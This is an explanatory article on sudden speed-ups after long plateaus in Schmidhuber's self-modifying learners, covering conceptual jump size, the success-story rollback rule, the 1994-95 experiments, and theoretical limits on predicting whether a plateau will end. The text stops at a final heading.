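# Sudden speed-ups after long plateaus in self-improving systems: revolutions and conceptual jump size

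## Self-improving learners, plateaus and revolutions

A self-improving learner is a computer system that changes its behaviour with experience and also changes the procedure by which it makes later changes. Such a system may show no improvement for longer than its whole earlier life and then improve many times in quick succession. Jürgen Schmidhuber (1994) reported this behaviour in a small learning program at the Technical University of Munich, in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*. He called the discovery that ends a standstill a "revolution", and the string of easier gains that follows it "evolution". In his account, the two differ in how much searching the system must do to find its next step. He called this amount the "conceptual jump size", a term he borrowed from Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of algorithmic probability.

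A long plateau in such a system's results may mean that it has reached its limit or that it is still searching for something that takes a long time to find, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

### Candidate programs and bias

In Solomonoff's and Schmidhuber's work, a learner tries out candidate programs and keeps what works. It cannot try them all at once, so it needs an order of preference. Its bias is the set of probabilities with which it tries the candidates. Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* uses the word this way, for a probability distribution over the programs that compute possible solutions.

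*The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013; first published in 1986) describes a gambling house that offers many bets, all with the same big prize. A gambler may place each bet only once. If every bet costs a dollar, the cheapest way to win is to start with the most likely bet and continue in order of decreasing probability.

Suppose the gambler has ranked a bet on a certain greyhound sixtieth, and that this bet will win but every bet he ranks above it will lose. He loses fifty-nine dollars before he reaches it. If he learns beforehand that greyhounds have been winning all week, he raises his estimate for all of them, the same bet moves up to fourth place, and he loses three dollars. The house offers the same bets at the same prices in both cases. Only his probabilities differ, and they change which bets he tries first. Any such change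 also means that he takes longer to reach the bets he has moved down the list.

Solomonoff replaces the bets with programs and the dollars with computing time, which turns the gambler into a learning machine. Schmidhuber's learner builds a program by drawing each instruction at random, according to stored probabilities that all start out equal. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions, so changing the probability of one instruction affects every program that contains it. If the probability of an instruction at a certain place rises from one in twenty to one in two, every program with that instruction in that place becomes ten times as likely.

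A change of this kind is a bias shift, which neither adds nor removes possible programs. Schmidhuber set a small minimum for every probability, so in principle the system could still run any program at the end that it could run at the start.

Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) gives the standard argument that every learning system needs a bias, and that faster and more effective learning requires a stronger one. But a strong bias also narrows what the system can learn and makes it more likely to get stuck at a local maximum, a result that no small change improves. The bias that made a learner quick may therefore later cause it to stall.

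### What makes a learner self-improving

A learner that changes its bias with experience is not necessarily self-improving. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes one learner that is self-improving and one that only changes its bias. The latter, adaptive Levin search, builds on Leonid Levin's search method, which gives each candidate program running time in proportion to its probability and doubles the total budget until a program works. When one does, a rule raises the probabilities of the instructions in it, at a rate chosen by the programmer. This makes the next search faster if the next problem resembles the last one. The rule itself never changes, so the learner makes the same kind of adjustment after every success.

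Their other learner follows the design of the 1994 report. Some of the instructions it can draw raise or lower the probabilities of instructions, including their own. A sequence of these instructions forms a small program that modifies the system, and this program has a probability like any other. One modification can therefore make later modifications of a certain type more likely. The system can find better ways to modify itself in the same way that it finds better routes through a maze.

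Even this learner has a part that it cannot alter. After each instruction, unless a modification is under way, a fixed routine calculates the reward per unit of time since the latest surviving modification began. It compares this with the rate since the previous surviving modification began, and restores the old probabilities if the latest has not done better. A modification gets credit for all the reward that follows it, so one that only makes later improvements possible can survive if those improvements come soon enough. The system can also delay the test, because it controls when a modification ends.

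Schmidhuber did not call a fixed algorithm "self-referential" if it only tunes the settings of another algorithm, as when a genetic algorithm (a search that mutates and recombines candidates) adjusts a neural network's learning rate. He argued that the extra level typically just postpones the problem of deciding which earlier change deserves credit for a later gain. His own learner is open to a similar objection, since the routine that judges its modifications is also fixed. But that routine only accepts or rejects modifications, and the system can still change the procedure that produces them. Self-improvement is thus a matter of how much of its own learning procedure a system can change.

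The extra freedom slows learning at first. Schmidhuber conceded that a conventional learner with the right built-in bias would be quicker on many toy tasks, because his system had to search for learning strategies as well as solutions. He expected that experience could outweigh this handicap in the long run. Learners with fixed rules also stall and recover, but a self-improving learner may find a better way of searching during a stall, and its past speed is then a poor guide to its future speed.

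### Records, plateaus and revolutions

A system's record is its best performance so far. A plateau is a period in which the record improves only trivially or not at all. Both terms refer to the best result rather than the average, so a learner on a plateau may still be getting better at repeating its best result.

A performance jump is a large gain in measured performance within a short time, however hard it was to find. A revolution is a discovery that is hard to find and that opens the way to a run of further improvements. Evolution is a sequence of improvements, each easy to find given the one before. The first term describes results, while the other two describe the search for improvements, so a performance jump and a revolution need not occur together. For example, an engineer who repairs a faulty sensor may raise a system's score overnight without any revolution, and a system may find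 a much better way of searching but perform no better for some time.

Schmidhuber wrote that his system had "apparently" made a revolutionary discovery, which he inferred from a flurry of broken records and the system's internal history. He made the link to conceptual jump size only informally. He also compared the pattern to the history of science. Hall makes the same comparison in more detail, arguing that the reigning paradigms limit what scientists can see at any given time, but that science moves through one paradigm shift after another over the long run.

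### Three shapes of progress

People who speak of "sudden progress" may have any of three curves in mind.

The simplest is a step up in level, where performance rises once and then stays flat, as it would after someone repaired the sensor. The gain does not make the next one come sooner.

A smooth curve that steepens through feedback looks quite different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out an example in which machines join the community of computer scientists who make computers cheaper. Let c be the size of that community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, R the rate of spending on artificial scientists, and A a constant that fits the historical fall in computing costs. Then

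dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

The community grows with the computing power that its budget buys, and computing power per dollar grows at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Because growth depends on the square of c, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive R. Solomonoff called this moment the "infinity point" and sensibly took it as a sign that the equations fail as it approaches. Growth in this model always accelerates, with no plateau, so someone who measures it regularly can see the acceleration well before the steep part.

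Schmidhuber's runs produced the remaining shape, a burst of improvements after a plateau. The record does not change for a long time, then several new records come close together, and then progress slows again. There is feedback here too, because one discovery makes others easier to find, but its effect comes in bursts. The curve is flat before the burst, so there is no acceleration to extrapolate.

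These three shapes are easy to confuse. When a plateau ends with one large gain, an observer cannot yet tell whether the gain is a single step or the start of a burst. If tests are far apart, all three can look like one big difference between two results.

The burst is also hard to reconcile with either side of an old dispute about self-improving machines. Hall describes one camp that speaks of the "bootstrap fallacy" and points to programs such as AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. These programs worked well for a time before they "ran out of steam". The other camp expects a feedback loop with rapid exponential growth. Hall sides with this second camp in the end, mainly because he can see no upper bound on what the scientific community as a whole can learn. Neither view easily explains a system that stalls, starts again and then slows down,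 so an observer who considers only these two views would take any long plateau as a sign that the program had run out of steam.

### What an observer can see

An external observer is someone who sees a system's performance over time but does not fully know its internal state or its environment. Observers can differ a good deal in how much access they have.

Customers usually see only a system's performance curve, as do regulators who receive only test scores. They can tell from the curve when records were set, how long plateaus lasted and whether performance jumped, but they can only guess whether a revolution caused the jump.

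Others can also read a system's internal logs. Whenever Schmidhuber's system changed a set of probabilities, it added an entry to a stored list, called a stack, with the time, the total reward so far and the old probabilities. It deleted the entry if it later undid the change. A reader of the stack can check whether surviving modifications accumulate while the record does not improve, and which instructions they affect. Schmidhuber cautioned that the system never has proof that a particular modification caused a gain, and that an apparent success may be a fluke with harmful consequences later.

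An observer with the full code and saved states can use the saved probabilities to calculate how likely the system is to try any given program, and hence roughly how long it would take to find it. Solomonoff (1985), in *MAIN Points of Algorithmic Probability*, presented this as the practical attraction of conceptual jump size, because one can plan a machine's training without running any programs. However, the calculation needs a particular solution to start from, so it doesn't directly help with a discovery that nobody has thought of yet.

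Knowledge of the environment may also be missing. In Schmidhuber's set-up, even the system's own working storage counts as part of the environment, because nothing resets it and the system keeps changing it unpredictably. He used "god-like" only for an external observer with enough additional knowledge to say which modifications were truly useful.

### Where the idea comes from

Solomonoff spent the 1980s designing a machine that would learn to solve problems of increasing difficulty. It would store its knowledge as a probability distribution over possible solutions and search in the order the distribution suggested. After each success, it would revise the distribution by looking for a shorter description that covered both its old knowledge and the new solution. A human operator could do this revision at first, and the machine would take over once it had learned enough. Solomonoff anticipated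 the objection that a machine cannot sensibly work on a description of part of itself, and replied that nobody need tell the machine that it is doing so. According to his *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, by 2002 he could pose the update as one of the system's regular problems, so that the entire system could in effect replace itself with a more efficient one.

Ray Solomonoff chose the name "conceptual jump size" by analogy with human problem solving. Grace Solomonoff recalls in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size* that Pac-Man interested him because a player goes a long time with little or no improvement and then suddenly plays much better. He attributed this to an unconscious jump to a new method of play. He wanted to keep such jumps small for his machine, so he planned training sequences, in which a teacher orders the problems so that each is within reach of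 a learner who has solved the earlier ones. Schmidhuber's learner had no teacher to arrange its steps. When the next useful discovery was far off, the system had to keep searching, and its performance did not improve until it made that discovery.

Solomonoff wrote that however long we have looked for a regularity in a string of symbols, we cannot rule out finding one in "10 minutes more". Schmidhuber extended this to learning systems, writing that even when a system appears stuck, an external observer "never can be sure" that it will not suddenly make a revolutionary discovery. Three years later, Schmidhuber and colleagues added that no reasonable statement is possible about the speed of improvement in general, because it depends so heavily on the environment and the system's initial instructions.

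An observer therefore cannot be certain, but still has to decide whether to keep paying for a stalled system, whether to rely on its present limits holding, and how often to test it. These decisions depend on what the plateau rules out, how large the next step is, how likely it is to come within a given time, and which signs might precede it.

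## The 1994–95 experiments in which long plateaus ended suddenly

The claim that a stalled learner may suddenly start improving quickly rests on three runs of one small program. Schmidhuber described them in technical report FKI-198-94, issued in November 1994 and revised on 31 January 1995. He wrote that the experiments were "not designed to impress" and were meant only to illustrate how his system worked.

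### How the learner changes itself

The learner has a row of storage cells with numbered addresses. Work cells hold ordinary data, and the environment writes its signals into some of them. Program cells hold instructions and their arguments, and each has its own probability distribution over its possible contents. In the first experiment, there were 19 possible contents, each with an initial probability of 1/19, or about 5%.

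A pointer marks one program cell at a time. The learner draws an instruction from that cell's distribution, draws the arguments from the cells that follow, and executes the result if it is valid. The pointer then moves on, unless the instruction was a jump. After an invalid instruction, the pointer returns to the first program cell.

Most instructions do arithmetic, copy data or jump. Only two, IncP and DecP, can change probabilities. IncP raises the probability P of one possible content of one cell, using a whole number c between 1 and 99:

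new P = 1 − (c/100)(1 − old P).

The probabilities of all the other contents shrink to c percent of what they were. With c = 50, a content that starts at 1/19 rises to about 0.53 in one step, and each of the others falls from about 0.053 to 0.026. DecP multiplies the chosen probability by c/100 and scales up the rest. Neither instruction has any effect if it would push a probability below 0.001.

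The first such change starts what Schmidhuber called a self-modification program, which ends when the learner happens to execute an instruction called EndSelfMod. Schmidhuber let the learner put off the fixed routine's test until then because reward may arrive long after the change that earned it, and because two changes may help together although each would do harm alone. Delay counts against the program, since its clock starts at the first change. The delay also cannot go on forever, because EndSelfMod always keeps some probability of being executed.

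Each entry on the learner's stack holds the old probabilities, the time, the total reward, the address of the changed cell, and a pointer to the first entry from the same self-modification program. The pointer lets the routine treat all the changes in one program as a unit.

### One rollback in numbers

Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t. A self-modification program that began at time s has a reward rate of (R(t) − R(s))/(t − s). The program survives only if this rate exceeds that of the previous surviving program, or the lifetime rate R(t)/t if the program is the oldest on the stack.

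Suppose program A begins at step 1,000, when the learner has earned 10 units of reward, and program B begins at step 3,000, when the total is 50. The rates below are in units per 1,000 steps.

| Step | Total reward | Whole life | Since A began | Since B began | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 80 | 20 | 23.3 | 30 | A and B survive |
| 5,000 | 90 | 18 | 20 | 20 | the routine undoes B |
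| 9,000 | 90 | 10 | 10 | – | the routine undoes A |

At step 4,000 the rates rise from left to right, as the rule requires. Reward then slows down. At step 5,000 B no longer beats A, so the routine restores the probabilities that B had changed. A still beats the lifetime average. If no further reward arrives, A stops beating that average at step 9,000 and the learner returns to its original bias. Restoring probabilities also takes time, which lowers the remaining rates a little, so one rollback can set off another.

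The routine cannot determine why reward slowed down, so it removes B even if the environment became harder at step 4,000. The rule also considers only reward per unit of time, not records, so changes can survive an entire plateau in the record as long as the learner collects its ordinary rewards faster than before.

Schmidhuber later named the rule the "success-story algorithm". In *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm* (2011), he still described it as a simple and general method "waiting to be re-discovered".

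### Writing thirty variables

In the first task, the learner had to set each of 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29, to its own number. Every 1,000 time steps, the environment counted the correct variables, gave that count as the reward and reset all the variables to zero. Variable 0 was therefore correct at the start of every round. Only one of the 19 instructions could write to the variables, and the learner had no built-in information about which one.

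Schmidhuber ran the learner for a billion time steps, which took about half a day on a workstation. As a control, he ran it with IncP and DecP switched off. The control's rewards averaged 1.41, mostly from variable 0, and did not improve. With self-modification, the learner earned a total reward of 18.7 million, about thirteen times as much as the control. Perfect performance from the first step would have earned 30 million.

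The learner changed itself often at first, 36,729 times in the first million steps and 9,045 times in the second. The routine undid almost all of these changes, and the stack then held 49 entries. After 10 million steps it held 66, and the average reward had reached 10.5.

At step 109,295,000 the learner wrote 21 variables correctly, its first result above 20. It did not beat this for another 98 million steps, about nine tenths as long as it had already run. It then wrote 23 at step 207,606,000, 24 at step 217,961,000, 25 at step 225,123,000 and 26 just 131,000 steps later, setting four records in less than 18 million steps. Progress then slowed, and the first perfect result of 30 came at about step 287 million.

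The average reward also rose over this period, from 10.5 at step 10 million to 18.2 at step 300 million. Schmidhuber gave no average for the plateau itself, so it is unclear whether the learner's results became more consistent while its best result stayed the same. He also did not give the size of the stack during the burst, but it held 131 entries at step 400 million and 185 at the end. He mentioned 167 entries at step 80 million, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts but would fit them well at step 800 million.

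In that snapshot of 167 entries, five had changed the probability of IncP in one particular program cell, and eight had changed the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. The learner had thus changed how often it modified itself, and the routine had not undone those changes.

### The maze

The second task was a maze of 9 by 6 squares, seven of them blocked, which Schmidhuber took from a 1991 paper by Richard Sutton. Each time the agent reached the goal, it received a reward of 100 and returned to the start. It could sense whether it was at the goal and which neighbouring squares were free, but not its own position, and many squares looked alike. Schmidhuber measured each trip in time steps, including the time the learner spent managing itself. The shortest route has 14 moves, so every trip took at least 14 steps.

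Without self-modification, the average trip took 12,637 steps. The best trip of the whole run took 168 and came after about 850 million steps. With self-modification, the average trip at the end of the run took 79.7 steps. (Schmidhuber's figure for the control's total reward is ten times what its average trip allows, presumably through a slip in the exponent, so the trip lengths make the safer comparison.)

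After 2.75 million time steps, the learner's best trip was down to 83 steps. It set no new record for the next 5.28 million time steps, almost twice as long as it had been running. Then it cut the record to 73, 68, 63, 57, 50 and 32 within about 2.5 million time steps. Progress slowed again, and the record was 22 when the run ended at a billion time steps.

In another run in the same maze, Schmidhuber gave the learner corrupted and unreliable inputs. It took 383 million steps to shorten its best trip to 51 steps, and over the next 533 million it improved only once, to 50. Around step 916 million it started to improve again, and it broke its record 13 times in about 100 million steps, reaching 20. Its best trip was 18 steps when the run ended after 1.5 billion steps. Schmidhuber reported no control run with corrupted inputs.

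| Run | Earlier life (steps) | Plateau (steps) | Plateau ÷ earlier life | Burst | Stack entries during the burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty variables | 109 million | 98 million | 0.9 | 4 records in 18 million steps | not reported |
| Maze | 2.75 million | 5.28 million | 1.9 | 6 records in 2.5 million steps | 25 to 32 |
| Maze, corrupted inputs | 383 million | 533 million | 1.4 | 13 records in about 100 million steps | 138 to 189 |

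The plateau was longer than the learner's whole earlier life only in the two maze runs. In the maze run with corrupted inputs, this holds only if the trip of 50 counts as trivial.

Schmidhuber noted that the stack grew "quite steadily" during both bursts in the maze. In the run with clean inputs, it gained slightly fewer than three entries per million steps during the burst, compared with an average of about three per million before it. With corrupted inputs, it grew more than three times as fast during the burst as it had on average before. Schmidhuber gave no counts from inside either plateau, so it is unclear whether the stack had stopped growing before the bursts began.

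### The comment on revolutions and evolutions

A short comment headed "Revolutions and evolutions", in section 5.3 of Schmidhuber's report, contains his warning that an observer can never be sure, the comparison with the history of science, and the informal link between revolutions and a high conceptual jump size. He based the warning on the unexpected, temporary speed-ups in these tasks, and the discovery he had in mind was a shift of bias. He also wrote that there is no significant theoretical limit to what such a system may learn, because its programming language is universal (it can express any computable procedure).

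Schmidhuber did not calculate a conceptual jump size for any change in the three runs, identify the change that started a burst, or set a threshold for "high". He gave no probability with his warning, so it holds even if a burst is extremely unlikely. The remark about theoretical limits concerns what the language can express, not how long the learner would take to find it. The actual learner also had finite storage, as he acknowledged for any such system.

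The waiting times do fit his description. In the maze with clean inputs, the learner needed 5.3 million steps to shorten its best trip from 83 to 73, then an average of half a million for each of the next five records. The biggest gain, from 50 to 32, came last. If the discovery at the start of the burst was the revolution, it mattered because it made later improvements easier to find, and its own effect on the record was modest.

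Still, a waiting time in a random search is partly luck. If records had come at random and at a constant rate, about one case in fifty would have a gap that took up as large a share of the total time as the maze plateau did. For the thirty variables, the figure is about one in seventy. Both figures make the pattern look more surprising than it is, because Schmidhuber picked out these stretches after he had seen the results.

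### What the runs leave open

Schmidhuber reported one run for each condition and wrote that he did not intend a statistically significant evaluation. The tasks were toy problems, and he noted that a different set of starting instructions could greatly reduce the time the maze took.

cybertronai's *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a recent test of the rollback rule, illustrates how far a single run can mislead. The task was to reach four different goals in a small maze, one after another. In the featured run, the learner with the rule reached the third goal in all of its final attempts, while the learner without the rule never did. Over ten runs with different random numbers, the success rates on that goal were 43% with the rule and 50% without it. Averaged over all four goals, the rule did help, with 83% against 70%. This learner used ordinary gradient updates and had no self-modifying programs,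 so the test has no direct bearing on Schmidhuber's bursts.

Turning off IncP and DecP in the controls removes nearly all learning, so the learner improved because it could change its probabilities. To show that it also had to change its own way of learning, Schmidhuber would have needed a control that adjusted its probabilities by a fixed rule.

A result in the 1997 journal paper suggests that a search can end a long plateau without any self-improvement. Schmidhuber and colleagues ran Levin search with fixed probabilities in a maze with 952 free squares. After 97,395,311 steps, the search found a four-instruction program that took the agent to the goal by a shortest path of 127 steps. The chance of drawing that program at random was about one in 3.8 million. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action, had not solved the maze after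 a billion steps. A version of Q-learning that could always tell its position in the maze needed about 695,000 steps. Levin search stopped at its first success, so no further improvements followed the jump in performance.

The 1997 paper contains less information about bursts. Its self-improving learner had one instruction for changing probabilities, which raised a chosen probability by 15%, and it could set how many rewards to wait for before the rollback rule evaluated its changes. It learned to compute five formulas, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. The environment gradually introduced harder formulas as the learner earned rewards faster. The learner needed about 10⁸ trials to find the hardest formula, while random search would have needed about 10¹⁷. It carried out about 500,000 modifications, of which some 200 survived to the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues plotted how often it modified itself,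 which rose early and fell when there was little left to learn, but they gave no history of records. They had also arranged the tasks in small steps, which made a long plateau less likely than in 1994.

They also described two agents that learned to open doors for each other and cut the average time to reach a goal by a factor of 60. This was the mean of four simulations, and such an average can look smooth even if each simulation progressed in bursts at different times.

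Another of their experiments shows that a learner may need to undo some of what it has learned before it can progress. A learner that combined adaptive Levin search with the rollback rule had to find a series of goals in a maze. After it solved the fifth, its probabilities favoured the shortest solution to that goal so strongly that the sixth became hard to find. As time passed without enough new reward, the rule undid some of the changes to these probabilities, and the learner then found the sixth goal sooner. In one version of the experiment, the rule cut the search for the first six goals from 553,000 steps to 331,000.

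In the same paper, Schmidhuber and colleagues listed among the limitations that no reasonable statement is possible about the speed of improvement. The rollback rule guarantees something only about the past. They pointed out that it does not guarantee more reward in every future interval of a given length, or that the learner will ever find the best behaviour. They added that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge in finite time either.

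Schmidhuber (1999) returned to this work in a book chapter, *A General Method for Incremental Self-Improvement and Multi-agent Learning in Unrestricted Environments*, and the learning curve again rose in steps. Two decades later, researchers rebuilt the system in *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* and suspected that the steps came from its poor perception. To interpret its inputs, the learner had to assemble a long sequence of simple instructions, and a partly finished sequence may earn no reward. The researchers therefore gave the learner a neural network that it could consult and modify.

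They tested both versions on ten difficult mazes for 80 million steps. The plain version improved early, then hardly at all, and ended at 2 to 2.5% of the best possible reward rate. The versions with a simple network kept improving and reached 7 to 10%. This supports the idea that the height of the steps depends on the instructions a learner starts with. It is weaker evidence that the plain version had reached its limit, because Schmidhuber's learner with corrupted inputs had been stuck for more than 500 million steps before its burst. The comparison is rough, since the researchers counted time differently from Schmidhuber.

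## What a long plateau does and does not rule out

Schmidhuber warned in a single sentence, with little argument, that an observer can never be sure that a plateau will last. His report and the theory of computation provide four premises for such an argument. A learner's past performance does not determine its future performance. The learner always keeps some chance of trying any program. Changes that earn nothing now may prepare later gains. Finally, no general method can work out how much better the best undiscovered program is. All four premises hold in some form, but they show less than they seem to.

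### Identical curves, different futures

For any learner that has spent a long time on a plateau, we could write another with the same code plus a counter and an instruction to switch to a much better program at the next step. Their curves are identical until that step, so an observer who has only the curve so far cannot tell which learner is running. The two programs can also be almost the same size, because counting to a billion takes only 30 bits.

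Edward Moore proved a general version of this in 1956 for finite-state machines, which have a fixed set of internal states and a rule for moving between them. Fields (2012) explains in *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* that the states and transitions an observer has recorded may make up the whole machine or only part of a larger one. Observation can therefore establish only a minimum number of states. Fields illustrates this with a Geiger counter, which gives the same reading for a cobalt source one metre away and a caesium source four times as strong at two metres. A second instrument that showed direction might distinguish the two. Similarly, a log of internal changes would distinguish many learners that have the same curve, but never all of them.

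Schmidhuber's learner draws its instructions at random, so even without a hidden counter, two copies with the same code, probabilities and history can diverge at the next draw. An observer who knew its complete internal state would still know only the odds of a jump.

The same construction also yields a learner that never improves again and one that collapses tomorrow, so the premise does not favor a speed-up. Fields points out that, under Moore's theorem, scientists can still model a system as if it had only the states they have seen. An observer may therefore reasonably believe that a plateau will last, as long as they treat this as a hypothesis.

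### The smallest possible chance

The minimum of 0.001 for every probability keeps each program possible in Schmidhuber's learner, but the chance of running it can be extremely small. With its three arguments, a single IncP instruction fills four program cells. If the bias is as unfavourable as it can be, each of the four contents has a probability of 0.001, so the chance of drawing all four in one attempt is

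0.001⁴ = 10⁻¹².

Filling four cells takes four time steps, so a life of 10⁹ steps allows at most 2.5 × 10⁸ attempts. The expected number of successes is 0.00025, so the learner has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ever running this instruction with these arguments. It would need about 4 × 10¹² steps to expect one success, or five and a half years on the 1994 workstation.

The next table shows the same calculation for three states of the learner's bias, using the 19 possible contents per cell of the thirty-variable task.

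| Bias towards the program | Chance per attempt, four cells | Expected successes in 10⁹ steps | Chance per attempt, eight cells | Expected successes in 10⁹ steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least favourable (0.001 per cell) | 10⁻¹² | 0.00025 | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Initial (1/19 per cell) | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,900 | 6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.007 |
| Most favourable (0.982 per cell) | 0.93 | 230 million | 0.86 | 110 million |

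The same program can therefore be almost certain to be found or practically out of reach, depending on a bias that the performance curve does not show. Both cases, and everything between them, count as "possible" in Schmidhuber's sense.

The bottom of the range is too pessimistic as a forecast. Many different programs may do the same job, and their probabilities add up. The learner can also make a program more likely in stages. Raising the probability of one cell's content from 0.001 to 0.5 makes the whole program 500 times as likely. But the minimum of 0.001 was Schmidhuber's choice, and a learner that can set a probability to zero may permanently rule out a program.

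### Preparation that brings no reward

Raising the probability of one cell's content may bring no benefit until the probabilities in the other cells shift too. Until then, the change has to survive the fixed routine that tests modifications.

The learner can delay this test, but only briefly compared with a plateau. Each instruction it draws has at least a 0.001 chance of being EndSelfMod, so the delay averages at most 1,000 instructions, or a few thousand time steps. The plateau in the maze with clean inputs lasted millions of time steps, so a preparatory change made early in it had to pass the test many times before the burst.

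A change could survive without contributing any reward itself. The routine undoes the latest changes first, so newer changes protect older ones. Schmidhuber observed that it hardly ever undid anything older than the ten latest surviving self-modification programs. Once the stack held 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed safe. He also noted that a useless or even harmful change can survive because later, useful ones make up for it.

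The learner can also get around the test by using the work cells. Nothing resets these cells, so the learner may write data there that become useful only when some later program reads them, and the stack will not record this. After 10 million steps of the thirty-variable run, almost all the work cells had changed from their initial values. The learner could therefore have been preparing during the plateaus, though the cause of the bursts is unknown.

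### How much improvement is left

Suppose a learner's task is to find the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols. The length of the shortest program that exists is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. An observer who could calculate this length would know how much the learner can still improve on its best program so far, but no procedure can calculate it for every string.

The proof assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. If the procedure is a million bits long, a program containing it can go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with a complexity of at least two million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are too few programs under two million bits to print every string. The additional instructions take perhaps a thousand bits, so a program of about 1,001,000 bits would print a string that no program under 2,000,000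 bits can print, which is impossible.

The learner can therefore improve its record whenever it finds a shorter program, but it has no general way to tell when it has found the shortest. This is why Solomonoff remarked that ten more minutes might reveal a regularity. Gregory Chaitin proved the stronger result that, for any fixed set of axioms, there is a limit above which the axioms cannot prove the complexity of any particular string to be.

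Two papers from 2026 extend this point to self-improving systems. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Reaching a performance level just above the current record is a property that some programs have and others lack, so no procedure can decide for every possible successor whether it would break the record.

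In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) show that any automatic gate that accepts or rejects every proposed successor to a system will misjudge some of them. Suppose that the present system outputs 0 and that outputting 1 would be an improvement. They construct a successor that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong either way. A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code like this. A gate that tosses coins can't keep its errors to a third of the time either, because a computer could simulate every sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict, which would always be right.

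Moser and colleagues also consider a task that sounds easier, in which a searcher receives the code of a generator that proposes successors and must return one improvement if the list contains any. A generator can defeat any searcher if its first proposal does the opposite of the searcher's answer and all the others are copies of the old system. So no procedure can determine, for every generator, whether any improvement remains. Otherwise, it could be turned into a searcher by running all the proposals side by side after each "yes" until one of them output 1.

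These proofs depend on programs that call the procedure that judges them, which a learner searching for a way through a maze has no reason to do. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the ingredients are classical and that their result about gates nearly restates Rice's theorem. The theorems rule out a method that works in every case, but a method may still work for a particular learner and task.

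### Finite machines

Undecidability concerns programs that may run forever, but real machines have limited time and memory. Moser and colleagues prove that the guarantees hold again if the list of proposals is finite and each one gets a fixed running time, because a searcher can then run them all. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only what a program does within a fixed number of steps. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, similarly considers Rice's theorem irrelevant to a system that will encounter only a limited number of events in its lifetime.

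For a finite machine, the obstacle is computing time. With 19 possible contents per cell, there are 130,321 four-cell programs. Running each for 1,000 steps would take less than two hours on the workstation of 1994. Doing the same for every eight-cell program would take 23 years, and for every twelve-cell program about three million years.

Moore's result also weakens for a finite machine. Without random draws or outside inputs, such a machine must eventually return to an earlier state, and then it repeats itself forever. A plateau that lasted more steps than the machine has possible states would therefore never end. But Schmidhuber's learner had 1,101 storage cells with 20,001 possible values each, which gives more than 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ combinations, far too many for any observed plateau to outlast.

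Exhaustive checking has limits even where it is feasible. A program that needs 1,001 steps to show a benefit fails a 1,000-step test. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the time-limited score rises with every update while the true score falls.

### The question of likelihood

A more serious objection is that the four premises hold for almost any open-ended search. They held in Schmidhuber's control runs, in which the learner could not change its probabilities. The control's reward curve did not determine its later rewards, every four-cell program kept its initial chance of about one in 130,000, far above the minimum, and the control could store useful data in its work cells. Yet its average reward did not improve in a billion steps. The argument applies equally to this learner and to the one that jumped, so it cannot show that a jump is likely.

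A long plateau therefore does not prove that a learner cannot improve. Estimating the probability of a jump requires further information, such as the learner's current bias or the history of comparable systems.

The length of a plateau is also some evidence of how hard the next improvement is to find. If an improvement has a constant chance p of turning up at each step, the chance of a plateau of n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. The maze plateau of 5.28 million steps therefore made it unlikely that the learner had been missing an improvement with odds better than about one in 1.8 million per step. Longer plateaus make it unlikely that the learner is missing even harder improvements. But this assumes that p stays constant, so it fails if the learner's bias has been shifting towards the improvement.

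### What would exclude a jump

The performance curve alone cannot rule out a jump. The clearest way to rule one out is to prove that the present performance is the best possible. In Schmidhuber's maze, the shortest possible trip takes 14 steps, so a learner that has made one cannot set another record. This minimum also limits the size of any jump before the learner reaches it. The run with clean inputs ended with a record of 22 steps, which could fall by at most eight. The average can still improve after the record reaches its limit. After its first perfect result, the thirty-variable learner raised its average reward from 18.2 to 23.7.

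Trying every candidate in a finite search space rules out a later jump only if each candidate would behave the same way on a second trial. In Schmidhuber's system a candidate might not, because the work cells can hold different data when the same program runs again.

Freezing a learner prevents a revolution, because its discoveries can no longer make later ones easier to find. A frozen learner can still set a record by luck, as the control in the maze did late in its run. Predicting that a plateau will last also requires checking that everything relevant has stopped changing. Schmidhuber remarked that even the control's steady reward in the thirty-variable task was not safely predictable, because its environment kept changing. Only a program with no random draws, no memory and unchanging inputs is certain to keep doing the same thing.

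Hardware can make a step impossible. The learner had fewer than a hundred program cells, so it could never store a program that needed more cells than it had. A time limit rules out less, because a random search might still find a very improbable program early.

Some jumps are impossible on any hardware. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) proves that a system which revises itself by computable steps can never decide more questions than its starting resources allow in principle, because a single program with the same resources could simulate the whole history of revisions. Self-improvement therefore cannot enable an ordinary computer to decide, for every program, whether that program ever stops. A system can still become faster, for example by storing its earlier answers in a table and looking them up when the same questions return.

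### Waiting for a proof

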